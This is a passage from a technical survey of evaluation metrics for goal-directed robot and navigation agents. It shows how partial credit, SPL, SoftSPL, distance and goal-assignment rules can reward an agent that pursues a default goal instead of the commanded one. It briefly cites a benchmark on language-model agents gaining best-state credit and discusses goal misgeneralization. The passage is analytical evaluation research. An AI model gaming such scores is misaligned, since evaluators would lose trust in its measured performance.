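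The corridor shows how large the disagreement can be. If the weak agent improves to a success rate of s, its score on the first rubric becomes (1 + 2s)/3, which exceeds the default agent's 0.78 only if s is greater than 2/3. The weak agent would therefore have to succeed more than twice as often as the default agent before partial credit ranked it higher. At a success rate of 1/2, it would clearly be the better agent but still score only 0.67.

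Chen and colleagues recorded partial credit for all five of their main tasks but left it out of their reported results because it added little to *per-object success*. This measure scores each object or part of the goal separately, so placing one of two syringes in a disposal box counts as one success out of two. Partial credit was identical to per-object success for the syringes, and it could only be 0 or 1 for a gear that either turns or doesn't. Credit for plugging in a USB-C cable depends on how far the plug has gone in, but only 3% of those scores fell strictly between 0 and 1. Partial credit added much detail only for routing a cable past two pegs into a port.

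This is good evidence that partial credit can be redundant once each object has its own score. It doesn't show that pass or fail for the whole episode would have been enough, since 43% of the final test episodes with syringes ended with exactly one syringe in the box. It also doesn't bear on default goals, because Chen and colleagues gave the same instruction in all 19 scenes of each task, so a program that always pursued one fixed goal could do as well as one that depended on the command.

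Partial credit can also reverse a ranking when no agent confuses its goals. When Yakefu and colleagues asked robots to fold a dishcloth twice and put it aside, π0.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and scored 24 points, while π0 never succeeded but scored 32. Ten attempts are too few to show which model folds better, but a reader would choose π0.5 by success rate and π0 by points.

### Credit for the best state and for the final state

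A partial-credit score also depends on when the evaluator checks the conditions. Let c(t) be the fraction of conditions satisfied at time t. The *final-state* score is c(T), where T is the end of the episode, and the *best-state* score is the largest value of c(t) during the episode. The best-state score is never lower than the final-state score, and it doesn't fall when an agent undoes its own work.

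*PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) measured how much this matters for language-model agents that edit records in a simulated system. It compared pairs of runs that ended with the same conditions satisfied, although one run may have satisfied more of them along the way. Best-state scoring gave that run an average of 0.252 extra credit on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 14 tests, an added action reversed some of the agent's progress. The final-state score dropped in all 14, but the best-state score dropped in none.

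As Yang and colleagues point out, the results on reversals follow directly from the definitions. The size of the extra credit is more informative, but it comes from runs designed to expose the weakness, so it doesn't show how often agents reverse their progress in ordinary use.

An agent that leaves the commanded goal for its default would benefit in the same way. A fourth corridor agent, for example, might always walk to the commanded goal, then go to D and stop there. If "moved toward" in the second rubric means being closer to the commanded goal than at the start, this agent's best-state score is a perfect 1.00. Its final-state score is 0.50, the same as the agent that went straight to D.

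The best-state score shows that the agent can reach every goal, and the final-state score shows that it doesn't stay there. As with the gap between oracle and ordinary success rates, the difference doesn't show why the agent leaves, since a clumsy robot that knocks the soup back out of the basket would also score lower on the final state.

Some steps shouldn't be scored from the final state. A robot has to lift the soup to put it in the basket, but the soup shouldn't still be in the air at the end. The evaluator can record such steps as events and check lasting conditions at the end. Chen and colleagues use both methods. The wrench must be on the hook when the episode finishes, but the gear only needs to have turned for one second after the robot pressed the start button.

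### Different causes behind the same score

Even with suitable steps and timing, a total score combines failures with different causes. Rasouli and colleagues argue that success rates and Q-scores give very little information about why robots fail. To find out, they had eight robotics experts watch 500 recordings of the winning policy, ten for each of 50 household tasks. The experts sorted the failures into ten categories, and failure to grasp an object affected the most tasks.

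They also found what they call *task confusion*, in which the robot mixed in actions from another task. For example, it put chicken on the shoe rack, or took a shoe to the kitchen and put it in the fridge. In *semantic confusion*, it mixed up objects. A robot told to put the chicken in the fridge loses the same credit whether it leaves the chicken on the shoe rack or drops it on the floor, because both fail the same subgoal. The first failure may call for better training on instructions, and the second may call for a better grip.

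Task confusion resembles default-goal collapse, but the experts' labels don't establish that the robot had a default goal. To establish that, researchers would need to see the robot favour the same destination under several different commands.

Reporting partial credit separately for each command gives some of this information. On the second corridor rubric, the default agent scores 1 on command D, 0.5 on N and 0 on F. The weak agent scores 0.67 on all three, and the random agent scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.33. The default agent's average of 0.50 is close to the random agent's 0.44, but only the default agent always completes one command and earns no credit for another.

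## Distance to the commanded goal

To score by distance, an evaluator needs only the positions of the agent and the goal, so nobody has to divide the task into steps. The score changes with every metre. For a robot arm that moves objects, the same formulas work with the object's position in place of the agent's. But like credit for goal-neutral steps, distance can reward an agent that is pursuing a different goal, because the agent can approach the commanded goal on its way there.

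### Final distance and progress

The *final distance* is how far the agent is from the commanded goal when the episode ends. Over the 36 corridor episodes, it averages 3.6 m for the weak agent, 7.3 m for the default agent and 9.8 m for the random agent. A final distance of 5 m is poor if the goal was 6 m away and good if it was 100 m away, so many researchers divide by the starting distance:

progress = 1 − final distance / starting distance.

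Progress is 1 if the agent ends at the goal, 0.5 if it ends half as far from the goal as it started, 0 if it ends equally far away, and negative if it ends farther away.

Distance is most useful when success is rare. In *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots to reach given coordinates in unfamiliar buildings. Such robots usually receive their exact position at every step. Without this information, their success rate fell from 94.8% to 9.9%. Success required stopping within 0.2 m of the goal, and the robots stopped an average of 1.57 m away. They were mostly going to the right area and misjudging where to stop, which the success rate alone would not show.

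A success rate near zero can also mean that the agent hardly moved. In *Answering Without Arriving*, Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested a robot that reached none of its targets in 200 episodes. To describe progress in such cases, they recorded the *distance reduction*, the starting distance minus the final distance. An agent can't get closer by more than the distance it travels, and this one travelled 1.03 m on average. Targets in another room were at least 4.5 m away at the start, so average progress in those episodes was at most about a quarter of the starting distance.

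Some papers use the same words for other quantities. *RAVEN* (Kim, Alama and colleagues, 2025) defines "Progress" as the share of target objects that a drone reaches, and the survey *Multimodal Perception for Goal-oriented Navigation* (2025) also defines it as a share of goals. Under RAVEN's definition, a drone that stops just short of its only target has a Progress of 0, even if it has covered nearly all of the distance.

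*SpatialMem* (2026) averages the final distance over failed episodes only, which can make an improved agent look worse. The default agent ends 12 failed episodes 2 m from N and another 12 20 m from F, for an average of 11 m. If it learned to reach N, only the failures to reach F would remain, and the average would rise to 20 m.

A final distance also doesn't show how close the agent came earlier. In *StopWatch* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a robot searching for a flower vase came within 0.25 m of it at step 40, turned away, and stopped 7.4 m from it at step 280. On goal categories absent from training, another robot came within 0.25 m of the goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in 52%. When Liu and colleagues told it at each step which objects were in view and how far away the goal was, it succeeded in 89%. Most of its failures near the goal therefore came from failing to recognize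 the goal or misjudging its distance.

### Adding path length

Neither success nor final distance shows whether the agent took a sensible route. Anderson and colleagues proposed *success weighted by path length* (SPL) for this purpose. For one episode it is

SPL = S · ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, ℓ is the length of the shortest path from the start to the goal, and p is the length of the path that the agent took. The overall score is the average over episodes. An agent that always succeeds but walks twice as far as necessary scores 0.5, and so does one that takes the shortest path but succeeds only half the time.

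Every failure still scores 0. Datta and colleagues therefore proposed *SoftSPL*, which replaces S with progress. Their formula allows negative values, as does the one in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022). *SimWorld Studio* (2026) sets negative progress to zero:

SoftSPL = max(0, progress) · ℓ / max(p, ℓ).

This minimum of zero is the *floor*. *Teledrive* (2024) defines progress as 1 − d / max(ℓ, d), where d is the final distance. This gives the same result, since it equals 0 whenever the agent ends farther away than it started. Two papers that both report SoftSPL may treat travel in the wrong direction differently, so a paper should print its formula.

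The agent without position information scored 0.096 on SPL and 0.726 on SoftSPL. With exact positions, it scored 0.866 and 0.865. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) interprets SPL as reflecting how well an agent knows its own position, and SoftSPL as reflecting how well it navigates. This is reasonable if the agent was pursuing the commanded goal, but SoftSPL could also be high because the agent was heading to a default goal near the commanded one.

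Combining progress with path length can also obscure large differences in success. Datta and colleagues added noise to the robots' movements and compared a conventional mapping and planning system with their best learned robot that had to estimate its own position:

| System | Success rate | SoftSPL | Average final distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 70.0% | 0.301 | 1.75 m |
| Learned | 6.0% | 0.576 | 1.84 m |

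The conventional system took inefficient routes, partly because one in ten of its actions was random, so it scored lower on SoftSPL. The two systems' average final distances are almost equal, but the conventional system's failures ended much farther from the goal. Since successful episodes end within 0.2 m, its failures must have averaged more than 5 m from the goal, while the learned robot's averaged about 2 m.

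A penalty for long paths is especially questionable when the agent has to search. Liu and colleagues left SPL out of their main results because an agent that doesn't know where the goal is can't be expected to take the shortest path. The penalty can also favour a default agent, which goes straight to its usual place. Suppose a searching agent in the corridor is told to find N but doesn't know where it is. It checks F first, then turns round and reaches N after walking 32 m in total. Its SoftSPL is 12/32, or 0.38. The default agent stops at D and scores 0.83, although it never reaches N.

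### Straight lines, walkable paths and steps

All these scores depend on how the evaluator measures distance. Anderson and colleagues recommend using the length of the shortest path the agent could walk, because a straight line may go through a wall.

Suppose a 6 m wall runs straight from a robot's starting point to the back of a building, with a room on each side. The commanded goal is at the back of the left-hand room, half a metre from the wall. The robot enters the right-hand room, where its default goal is, and stops at the back, also half a metre from the wall. To reach the commanded goal, it would have to walk back to the start and up the other side.

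| Type of distance | Start to goal | Stopping point to goal | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | about 6 m | 1 m | 0.83 |
| Shortest walkable path | about 6 m | about 12 m | −1 |

The robot is now close enough to the goal in a straight line that it would pass a success test with a tolerance of 1 m, but its walkable distance to the goal is twice what it was at the start.

*OpenFrontier* (2026) counts an episode as a success if the robot stops within a straight-line distance of 1 m from the object and could see it from there by turning or looking up or down. A robot separated from the object by a wall would fail the visibility condition, but this condition wouldn't correct a progress score computed from straight-line distances. Walkable distance also has a practical problem, because it is infinite if no path exists. *OpenFrontier* excludes such episodes.

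The shortest path may not be the quickest. One simulated robot in *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (Yokoyama, Ha and Batra, 2021) can either move forward 0.25 m or turn 10° at each step. A goal 5 m straight ahead is 20 steps away. A goal 1 m behind the robot is 22 steps away, because turning round takes 18. SPL doesn't penalize pauses or turning on the spot, because they add no length to the path. Yokoyama and colleagues therefore replace SPL's two path lengths with the shortest possible time and the time the robot took. On a real robot, a model that could turn while moving travelled 35% faster than one that had to stop to turn, although both had the same top speeds.

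More generally, an evaluator can measure distance as the expected number of steps a competent policy would need to reach the goal. This helps when physical distance doesn't reflect how much the agent still has to do. A spoon in a closed drawer may be 10 cm from a robot's gripper, but the robot has to open the drawer first. The result depends on which policy the evaluator chooses. The agent under test would be a poor choice, because a default agent in the corridor would never reach N.

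When the goal is an object category, the evaluator also has to know where every object in that category is. Liu and colleagues found that a benchmark could fail a robot for stopping at a couch because the couch was labeled "sofa". A distance calculated from the same labels would be measured to some other couch. Liu and colleagues merged equivalent names and removed about 23% of the episodes in one test set because objects had missing or incorrect labels.

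A better measure of distance prevents the error at the wall, but it doesn't help with D and N in the corridor. No wall separates them, so N is close to D by all three measures.

### Credit for stopping near a familiar goal

Let s be the starting point and g the commanded goal, and write dist(x, y) for the distance from x to y. An agent that always stops at its default goal D has a final distance of dist(D, g), so its progress is

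1 − dist(D, g) / dist(s, g).

This score is positive whenever D is closer to the commanded goal g than the start s is, and it approaches 1 as dist(D, g) becomes small compared with dist(s, g). An agent can therefore score well without using the command.

When the command is N, these distances are 2 m and 12 m, so the default agent scores 1 − 2/12, or 0.83. The weak agent scores 1 in the 4 episodes that reach N and 0.5 in the 8 that stop halfway, for an average of 0.67. The default agent therefore scores higher without ever reaching N, although the weak agent always heads for N and sometimes reaches it. If the weak agent still stopped halfway in its failed episodes, it would have to reach N in more than two thirds of all episodes to score higher than the default agent.

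N gives a high score partly because it lies directly beyond D, but direction matters little when two goals are this close. If D is 10 m from the start, any goal 2 m from D is between 8 m and 12 m from the start, so an agent that stops at D makes progress of at least 1 − 2/8, or 0.75, toward it.

Moving the start farther away raises the default agent's credit even more. If the agent had to walk 100 m to D, and N were still 2 m beyond it, the default agent would score 0.98 on N. The weak agent would still average 0.67, because covering half the corridor earns the same credit at any length. Long episodes can therefore make an agent with a default goal look better, although they are often meant to be harder.

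The first three columns below contain the complete results for the corridor, before a floor is applied to individual episodes. The last two contain the averages over all 36 episodes.

| Agent | D commanded | N commanded | F commanded | Average, no floor | Average, floor at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.00 | 0.83 | −1.00 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Weak | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0.27 | 0.33 | −0.40 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

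The weak agent ranks first on both averages, which is an improvement on success rate and SPL, where all three agents score 0.33. But this ranking depends on the test including F. With only D and N as commands, the default agent would average 0.92 and the weak agent 0.67.

### What the floor hides

When the command is F, the default agent walks 10 m in the opposite direction and finishes 20 m from the goal, so its progress is −1. Flooring progress at 0 gives it the same score as an agent that never moved. This change reduces the weak agent's lead from 0.39 to 0.06, so a reader might conclude that the two agents are about equally good at approaching commanded goals.

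The floor raises the random agent's average even more, from 0.07 to 0.51. Without the floor, it barely outscores an agent that stands still, which gets 0, because its journeys away from the goal nearly cancel out its journeys toward it.

Without the floor, a single episode with a nearby goal can dominate the average. If a goal were 1 m from the start in the opposite direction from D, an agent that went to D would finish 11 m from the goal and score −10, cancelling out ten perfect episodes. Removing the floor also makes SoftSPL reward wandering when the agent ends farther from the goal than it started, because the path-length factor shrinks negative scores as well as positive ones. An agent that ends 20 m from F scores −1 if it walked straight to that point but only −0.25 if it took a 40 m path.

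A simple solution is to keep the floor and also report how many episodes ended farther from the goal than they began. In the corridor, this happens in 12 of 36 episodes for the default agent, 16 for the random agent and none for the weak agent. An evaluator could also report average progress for each command, which would show the default agent's −1 on F. A floored average can completely hide travel in the wrong direction, although such travel doesn't prove that an agent has a default goal, since the random agent does it too.

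### Placing goals away from the default

Given the derivation, a better test might use held-out goals far from the default, so that an agent can't get much credit for going to the default. Evaluators can also report progress separately for goals at different distances from the default.

Keeping the distance from the start constant helps, because two goals equally far from the default can otherwise give very different scores. In the corridor, goals at +5 m and +15 m are both 5 m from D, but an agent that stops at D scores 0 for progress toward the first and 0.67 toward the second.

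Suppose instead that the agents are in an open field, where D and all the other goals are 10 m from the start but in different directions. The default agent still goes to D, and the weak agent still reaches one third of its goals and stops halfway to the rest. Their average progress without a floor would be:

| Distance from D to the commanded goal | Default | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.80 | 0.67 |
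| 5 m | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 m | 0 | 0.67 |
| 20 m | −1 | 0.67 |

The default agent's progress declines linearly as the goal moves away from D, while the weak agent's doesn't change. With a floor, the default agent's last two rows would both be 0.

A real agent may produce a less clear pattern. Goals far from the default may also be less familiar, so an agent that tries for them may fail more often, and its progress would decline too. The size of the decline helps distinguish the two failures. An agent that tries but stops early should still have positive progress, whereas one that goes to D should have the negative values the formula predicts. A mixture of the two would fall in between.

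If goals were evenly spread in every direction, an agent that always went to D would average −0.27 without a floor and 0.16 with one. Both are far below the 0.726 SoftSPL of the robot without position information. The comparison is rough because buildings restrict where a robot can go, but it makes it unlikely that the robot's near misses came from favouring a single direction.

Researchers can't always choose the goals' locations. On a small table, every object may be close to the default goal, and in a kitchen, the fridge may be beside the sink. In those cases, researchers could compare the agent's distance to the commanded goal with its distance to the default goal.

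### An index between the default and the commanded goal

One way to make this comparison is with an index constructed here for the corridor test. If the agent stops at x, its score is

index = (dist(x, D) − dist(x, g)) / dist(D, g).

The index is +1 if the agent stops at the commanded goal g, −1 if it stops at the default D and 0 if it stops equally far from both. If distance is the same in both directions, the index stays between −1 and +1, because the agent's distances to D and g can't differ by more than the distance between D and g. The index is undefined when the commanded goal is D, because the denominator is zero.

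When F is the commanded goal and the weak agent stops halfway, at −5 m, it is 15 m from D and 5 m from F. Its index is (15 − 5)/20, or +0.5, which correctly shows that it went toward F. But when N is the commanded goal and the agent stops halfway, at +6 m, it is 4 m from D and 6 m from N. Its index is then (4 − 6)/2, or −1, the same as if it had stopped at D.

The average index for each agent is as follows, with an agent that never moves for comparison:

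| Agent | N commanded | F commanded |
|---|---|---|
| Default | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Weak | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| Random | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Never moves | −1.00 | 0 |

The index distinguishes all four agents for F, but for N it does not distinguish the weak agent from the random one, or the default agent from one that never moves.

This happens because D lies on the way to N. The index is −1 everywhere from the start to D, so an agent that has set off for N but not passed D scores the same as one that hasn't moved. Subtracting the index at the start wouldn't help, because the weak agent, halfway to N, and the default agent would then both score 0. Agents walking to N and to D take the same path for the first 10 m. If both stop halfway, they are only 1 m apart, which is too little to reveal their goals if stopping points vary much.

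Goals still need to be placed carefully, because the index works better if the default and the commanded goal are equally far from the start and in different directions. The index is then 0 at the start, so any positive score means that the agent finished closer to the commanded goal than to the default. If those directions were at right angles in an open field, an agent halfway to the commanded goal would score about +0.44.

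A high index shows only that the agent ended up on the commanded goal's side, not that it reached the goal. In the corridor, every point beyond N scores +1, so an agent that ran 20 m past N would get a perfect index. The final distance is still needed to show how close the agent came.

### Following the described route

Some commands describe a route as well as a destination, as in "go past the stairs, then turn left into the bedroom". An agent can then reach the right endpoint without following most of the instruction. *Stay on the Path* (Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues, 2019) gives an early example in which a robot took a shortcut to the goal and scored a perfect 1.0 on SPL. Another path that stayed close to the described route scored only 0.17, because that route was much longer than the shortcut.

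They proposed a *coverage score* (formally, coverage weighted by length score, or CLS), which is the product of two parts. The first measures how close the agent came to each point on the described route. A point earns full credit if the agent passed through it, and otherwise the credit declines exponentially with distance. The second part reduces the score if the agent's path is longer or shorter than expected for the amount of the route it covered. The shortcut scored 0.23 and the path that stayed near the route scored 0.87, which reversed their ranking.

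To test this on trained agents, Jain and colleagues joined pairs of short routes into longer ones with more turns. The described routes averaged 20.2 m, about twice as long as the shortest path to the goal. They trained one agent with rewards for approaching and reaching the goal, and another with rewards for reaching the goal and following the route. In unfamiliar buildings, the results were:

| Agent | Success rate | SPL | Coverage score | Average final distance |
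|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the goal | 28.6% | 10.2% | 20.4% | 8.45 m |
| Rewarded for the goal and route | 26.1% | 7.7% | 34.6% | 8.08 m |
| Random walk | 13.8% | 2.2% | 22.3% | 10.4 m |

The agent rewarded for reaching the goal did better on SPL, but its coverage was 20.4%, lower than a random walk's 22.3%. When Jain and colleagues gave the agents only the end of each instruction, this agent's coverage didn't change, so its route seems to have depended little on the missing part. The other agent's coverage fell from 34.6% to 25.3%. The random walk is a useful baseline because a coverage score well above zero may be very weak evidence that an agent followed the instruction.

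Coverage doesn't solve the problem of nearby defaults either. Suppose the command is to walk straight along the corridor to N. If we mark the route at every metre and let the credit decline over 1 m, the default agent scores 0.84 and the weak agent averages 0.67. These scores are almost the same as their progress scores, because the default agent walks 10 m of the 12 m route before it stops at D.

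## Deciding which goal an episode went to

A distance score shows how far from the commanded goal an agent stopped, but not which goal it went to instead. To count episodes that went to a wrong goal, an evaluator needs an *assignment rule*, which matches each episode to a goal or to "none".

Success rates can't replace such a rule, even with a correction for guessing. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboSPA*, had simulated robots pick out one object from several candidates. With n objects, their corrected score is

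100 · (SR − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n).

A robot that always succeeds scores 100, and one that chooses at random but never fumbles scores 0. With two objects, a robot that always chooses the right one but drops it in 60% of episodes has a success rate of 40% and a score of −20, which is lower than the score for guessing. One VLA model, RDT, succeeded in 10% of episodes on the easiest shape tasks and scored −80. That score could come from bad choices or from a bad grip. In their failure analysis, Fan and colleagues do distinguish selecting the wrong object from mishandling the right one.

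### First, any or final goal

In the corridor, an evaluator could assign an episode to the goal where the agent finally stopped, to the first goal it touched, or to every goal it touched. If touching a goal means coming within 1 m of it, the rules give the following numbers of episodes, out of 36, with a goal other than the commanded one:

| Agent | Final goal | First goal touched | Any goal touched |
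|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Weak | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Random | 24 | 24 | 28 |

The weak agent never heads for a wrong goal, but both touch rules record four visits to D because its four successful trips to N have to pass through D. A perfect agent would look worse, with 12 such visits. The first-goal rule can never record N, so when N is the command, it gives a perfect agent and the default agent identical results.

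One remedy is to exclude episodes where the agent can't reach one goal without touching another. Langosco and colleagues did this with an agent that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze. They tested it with a yellow gem and a red line to see whether it would follow colour or shape. It went to the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there. This method works when the objects' positions vary, but in the corridor it would remove every trip to N.

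The first goal is still the right thing to record if the question is what the agent chose before it had a chance to correct itself. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *OA-WAM*, tested a robot policy that tracks each object by a fixed identity against a version without this feature. The scenes came from LIBERO, with a changed camera angle, layout or starting pose. The first *stable grasp* decided the category: both fingers had to hold one object at least 1 cm above its starting height for three consecutive simulator steps. Adding up their results over 1,084 matched pairs of trials gives:

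| First stable grasp | Without identity tracking | With identity tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed object | 787 trials, 610 successes | 841 trials, 675 successes |
| Another object | 190 trials, 41 successes | 134 trials, 60 successes |
| No grasp | 76 trials, 1 success | 80 trials, 2 successes |
| Ambiguous | 31 trials, 1 success | 29 trials, 0 successes |

With identity tracking, the robot picked up the wrong object first less often, and it recovered from that mistake in 45% of cases, compared with 22% without tracking. Scoring only the final goal would miss the mistakes that the robot corrected, while scoring only the first grasp would count 101 successful trials as wrong goals. Even a careful definition of a grasp misses some cases. In three successful trials with no recorded grasp, the robot must have moved the object without ever holding it in a way that met the definition.

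A final state can also satisfy two goals at once. Liu and colleagues changed which grocery item a robot was told to put in a basket, without changing the scene. In 1,500 trials of their full system, the basket ended up with only the new item 988 times, only the original item 169 times, both items 173 times and neither item 170 times. They count the trials with both items as following the new instruction, but also report them separately. A user who wanted only the new item might count those trials as failures.

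### Approach, contact, lift and completion

For a robot arm, the evaluator also has to decide what counts as going to an object. *InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated scenes in which several objects are within reach and only the instruction identifies the right one. It records a *Reach* when the gripper comes within a set distance of the instructed object, and a *Lift* when the robot grasps and raises it. In 100 pick-and-place episodes, π0.5 reached the instructed object in 88, lifted it in 48, approached the right destination in 37 and completed the placement in 36.

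Approaching an object is the weakest evidence of which goal a robot pursued. It can be measured even for robots that can't grip anything, but a gripper in a crowded scene comes near many objects. When Zhao and colleagues removed the instruction, π0.5 still came within reach of some object in all 100 scenes.

Fang and colleagues record whether the robot touches the object named in the instruction, which rules out episodes where the arm only passes near it. However, an arm can knock one object on its way to another. A lift is better evidence of the robot's choice because robots rarely lift something by accident, but many attempts end without one. On a task with familiar object categories, GR00T N1.7 reached the instructed object in 76 of 100 episodes and lifted it in only 17.

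Completion is the strongest evidence because it shows that both the object and the destination were right, but requiring it discards the most episodes. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, trained a robot to put a green mug on a plate and then asked for the pink one. After standard training, it picked up the green mug in 90% of trials. With their method, which preserves more of the model's knowledge from before robot training, it picked up the pink mug in all 20 trials but placed it in only 8. A completion rule would assign the other 12 to "none", although the robot had chosen the right mug.

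Counting only strong evidence, such as lifts, can also exaggerate how much a robot favours a default goal. A robot might go for the soup and the ketchup equally often but, having practised only with the ketchup, lift it in 80% of its attempts at it and the soup in only 20% of its attempts at that. Ketchup lifts would then outnumber soup lifts four to one. Reporting approaches alongside lifts would show that the robot has no such preference.

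Zhao and colleagues also report how often π0.5 reached or lifted any object at all. They kept 100 scenes fixed and changed only the instruction:

| Instruction | Reached instructed object | Lifted instructed object | Reached any object | Lifted any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original object | 74% | 48% | – | – |
| Another visible object | 72% | 53% | – | – |
| Just "object" | – | – | 100% | 66% |
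| None | – | – | 100% | 64% |
| An object not in the scene | – | – | 99% | 66% |

The model could switch to another visible object about as well as it could find the original one. But it also lifted something in about two thirds of the scenes where no object matched the instruction, so the instruction affects which object it grasps more than whether it grasps one.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the 66% and 48% lift rates are not directly comparable, so the 18-point difference is not the rate at which the robot lifts a wrong object in ordinary episodes. An episode with a valid target may end as soon as the robot lifts that target, while the others run for the full time, which gives the robot more chances to lift something. The instructions also differ. A fair comparison would record both rates in the same episodes and end each episode at the first lift of any object.

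### Labels from human viewers

A person watching a video can notice things that a contact rule can't. Dalal and colleagues watched all the failed episodes of their single-arm robot and sorted the ones with a clear cause into six types. One was a near miss, and the other five were:

| Type of failure | Standard training | Their method |
|---|---|---|
| Approached the wrong object | 10 | 1 |
| Chose an object with similar features | 7 | 0 |
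| Repeated a movement from training | 15 | 9 |
| Reached the target but didn't descend to grasp it | 15 | 8 |
| Grasped the target but released it badly or not at all | 12 | 13 |

Repeated movements are the most useful category here because automatic rules can easily miss them. If someone has moved the broccoli, a robot that defaults to a movement rather than an object may reach for the broccoli's old position and close its gripper on nothing. A contact rule would record "none", the same as for a clumsy attempt at the right object.

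The categories overlap. A robot that takes the green mug instead of the pink one has approached the wrong object, chosen one with similar features and perhaps repeated a movement from training. A rate of 90% over 20 trials is 18 such episodes, but the first two rows for standard training add up to only 17. If the table counts episodes, the labellers must have put at least one of the 18 in another category or left it out.

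People are more likely to agree about what happened in an episode than about why. Anyone can see which mug left the table, but a viewer has to know what the training movements looked like to decide that the robot repeated one. An evaluator could check a "repeated training movement" label by measuring how closely the robot's path matches the nearest demonstration. Labels for unclear failures are the least reliable. Leaving those failures out, as Dalal and colleagues did, makes the remaining labels more reliable but less representative.

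Labellers who know which system they are watching may also favour the one they expect to do better. Hiding the system's name helps, as does having two people label each video independently. Their raw agreement can be misleadingly high if one label is very common. Suppose each person labels 80 of 100 failures "bad grasp" and 20 "wrong object", and they agree on 80 videos. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 68 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for chance agreement, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning the level expected by chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

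### Inferring a goal from actions

Many failed episodes end before the agent touches anything. Their reached goal is "none", but the agent's actions may still indicate which goal it was pursuing. The evaluator can work out how well each candidate goal explains those actions.

A simple measure is the share of actions that are optimal for a goal, meaning that they lie on a shortest path to it. Arghal and colleagues calculated this share for the commanded goal as the language model GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid one square at a time. It fell from 97.3% on grids of 7 by 7 squares to 78.7% on grids of 15 by 15. Because a low share can mean that the maze was hard rather than that the agent pursued a different goal, it is more useful to compare the shares for different goals in the same episode. When the weak agent in the corridor stops at −5 m, all its steps are optimal for F and none are optimal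 for D or N.

A more formal version compares how probable the agent's actions are under each goal. Suppose an agent in a grid takes the best action for its goal with probability 0.85 and each of the other three actions with probability 0.05. An action that is best for goal A but not for goal B is 17 times as likely under A (0.85 / 0.05), so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by 17. Three such actions multiply them by 4,913. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent. An agent that misjudges its position may make the same mistake at every step, which makes the evidence for a wrong goal look much stronger than it is.

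Arghal and colleagues found some evidence of such misjudgments. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activations, including where the agent and goal were. On average, 57.9% of the actions that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. The reconstructions were rough, and some actions would match by chance because only four are possible. Still, an agent that heads for the wrong square may be pursuing the commanded goal but misjudging where that goal is.

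Optimal actions can also hide a preference. In another test, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. Every step along that route is optimal, so the share of optimal actions can't reveal an attraction to the key. Arghal and colleagues could detect it only because they had made the two routes equally short and ran the same mazes without the key for comparison.

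### The agents-and-devices test

These methods assume that the agent was pursuing some goal. Langosco and colleagues used a test from earlier work by Orseau and others to check this assumption. It compares two explanations of a path. In the first, an *agent* is heading for some goal and occasionally errs. In the second, a *device* follows a fixed rule that links what is directly in front of it to an action, such as "if there is a wall ahead, go left". For each explanation, the test averages the probability of the path over all the possible goals or rules:

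p_agent(path) = Σ p(path | goal) · p(goal)

p_device(path) = Σ p(path | rule) · p(rule)

If the first number is larger, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. The evaluator can then compare the individual goals to see which best explains the path.

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues tried this on a grid of 20 by 20 squares with four kinds of path. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation:

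| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the training position, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves, unless it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classified the path to the old position as goal-directed and the mostly random one as mechanical, so it distinguished a wrong goal from a failure of capability. But the researchers constructed these paths to represent each kind of behaviour rather than taking them from a trained agent, so the result shows that the definition works in clear cases, not that it can diagnose a real robot. They also note that sensible prior probabilities for the goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

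The test also needs an environment where goals and simple rules lead to different behaviour. In a straight corridor, the rule "if the way ahead is clear, go right" explains the default agent's walk almost as well as a goal at D. A maze with turns would separate the two explanations better.

### When the routes haven't diverged

The routes to D and N are the same for the first 10 m, so no assignment rule can determine which of the two the weak agent was pursuing when it stops at +5 m or +6 m. Prior probabilities don't help, because if the evaluator assumes in advance that agents usually go to D, the calculation will return D only because of that assumption.

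The evaluator should report such episodes as "undetermined". Of the weak agent's 24 unfinished episodes, 8 clearly went toward F and 16 are undetermined between D and N. Assigning each one to the nearest goal would put all 16 at D, including 8 where the command was N. The weak agent would then appear to go to the default in two thirds of the episodes where the command was N, although it has no default goal. Assuming that it was heading for the commanded goal would be just as arbitrary, since an agent that always sets off for D and stops early would get the same credit. For the 12 episodes where the command was N, the evaluator can say only that between 0 and 8 went toward the wrong goal.

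Changing the environment can narrow this range when more episodes of the same kind wouldn't. In CoinRun, running to the right and running to the wall at the end of the level looked the same, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued to the right every time.

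## Scoring the commanded goal and the default goal side by side

Evaluators can often guess which wrong goal an agent will go to, so they don't always have to infer it from the agent's path. They can name the suspected default goal in advance, command a different goal, and test every episode for success on each goal separately. An episode can then succeed on only the commanded goal, only the default goal, both or neither.

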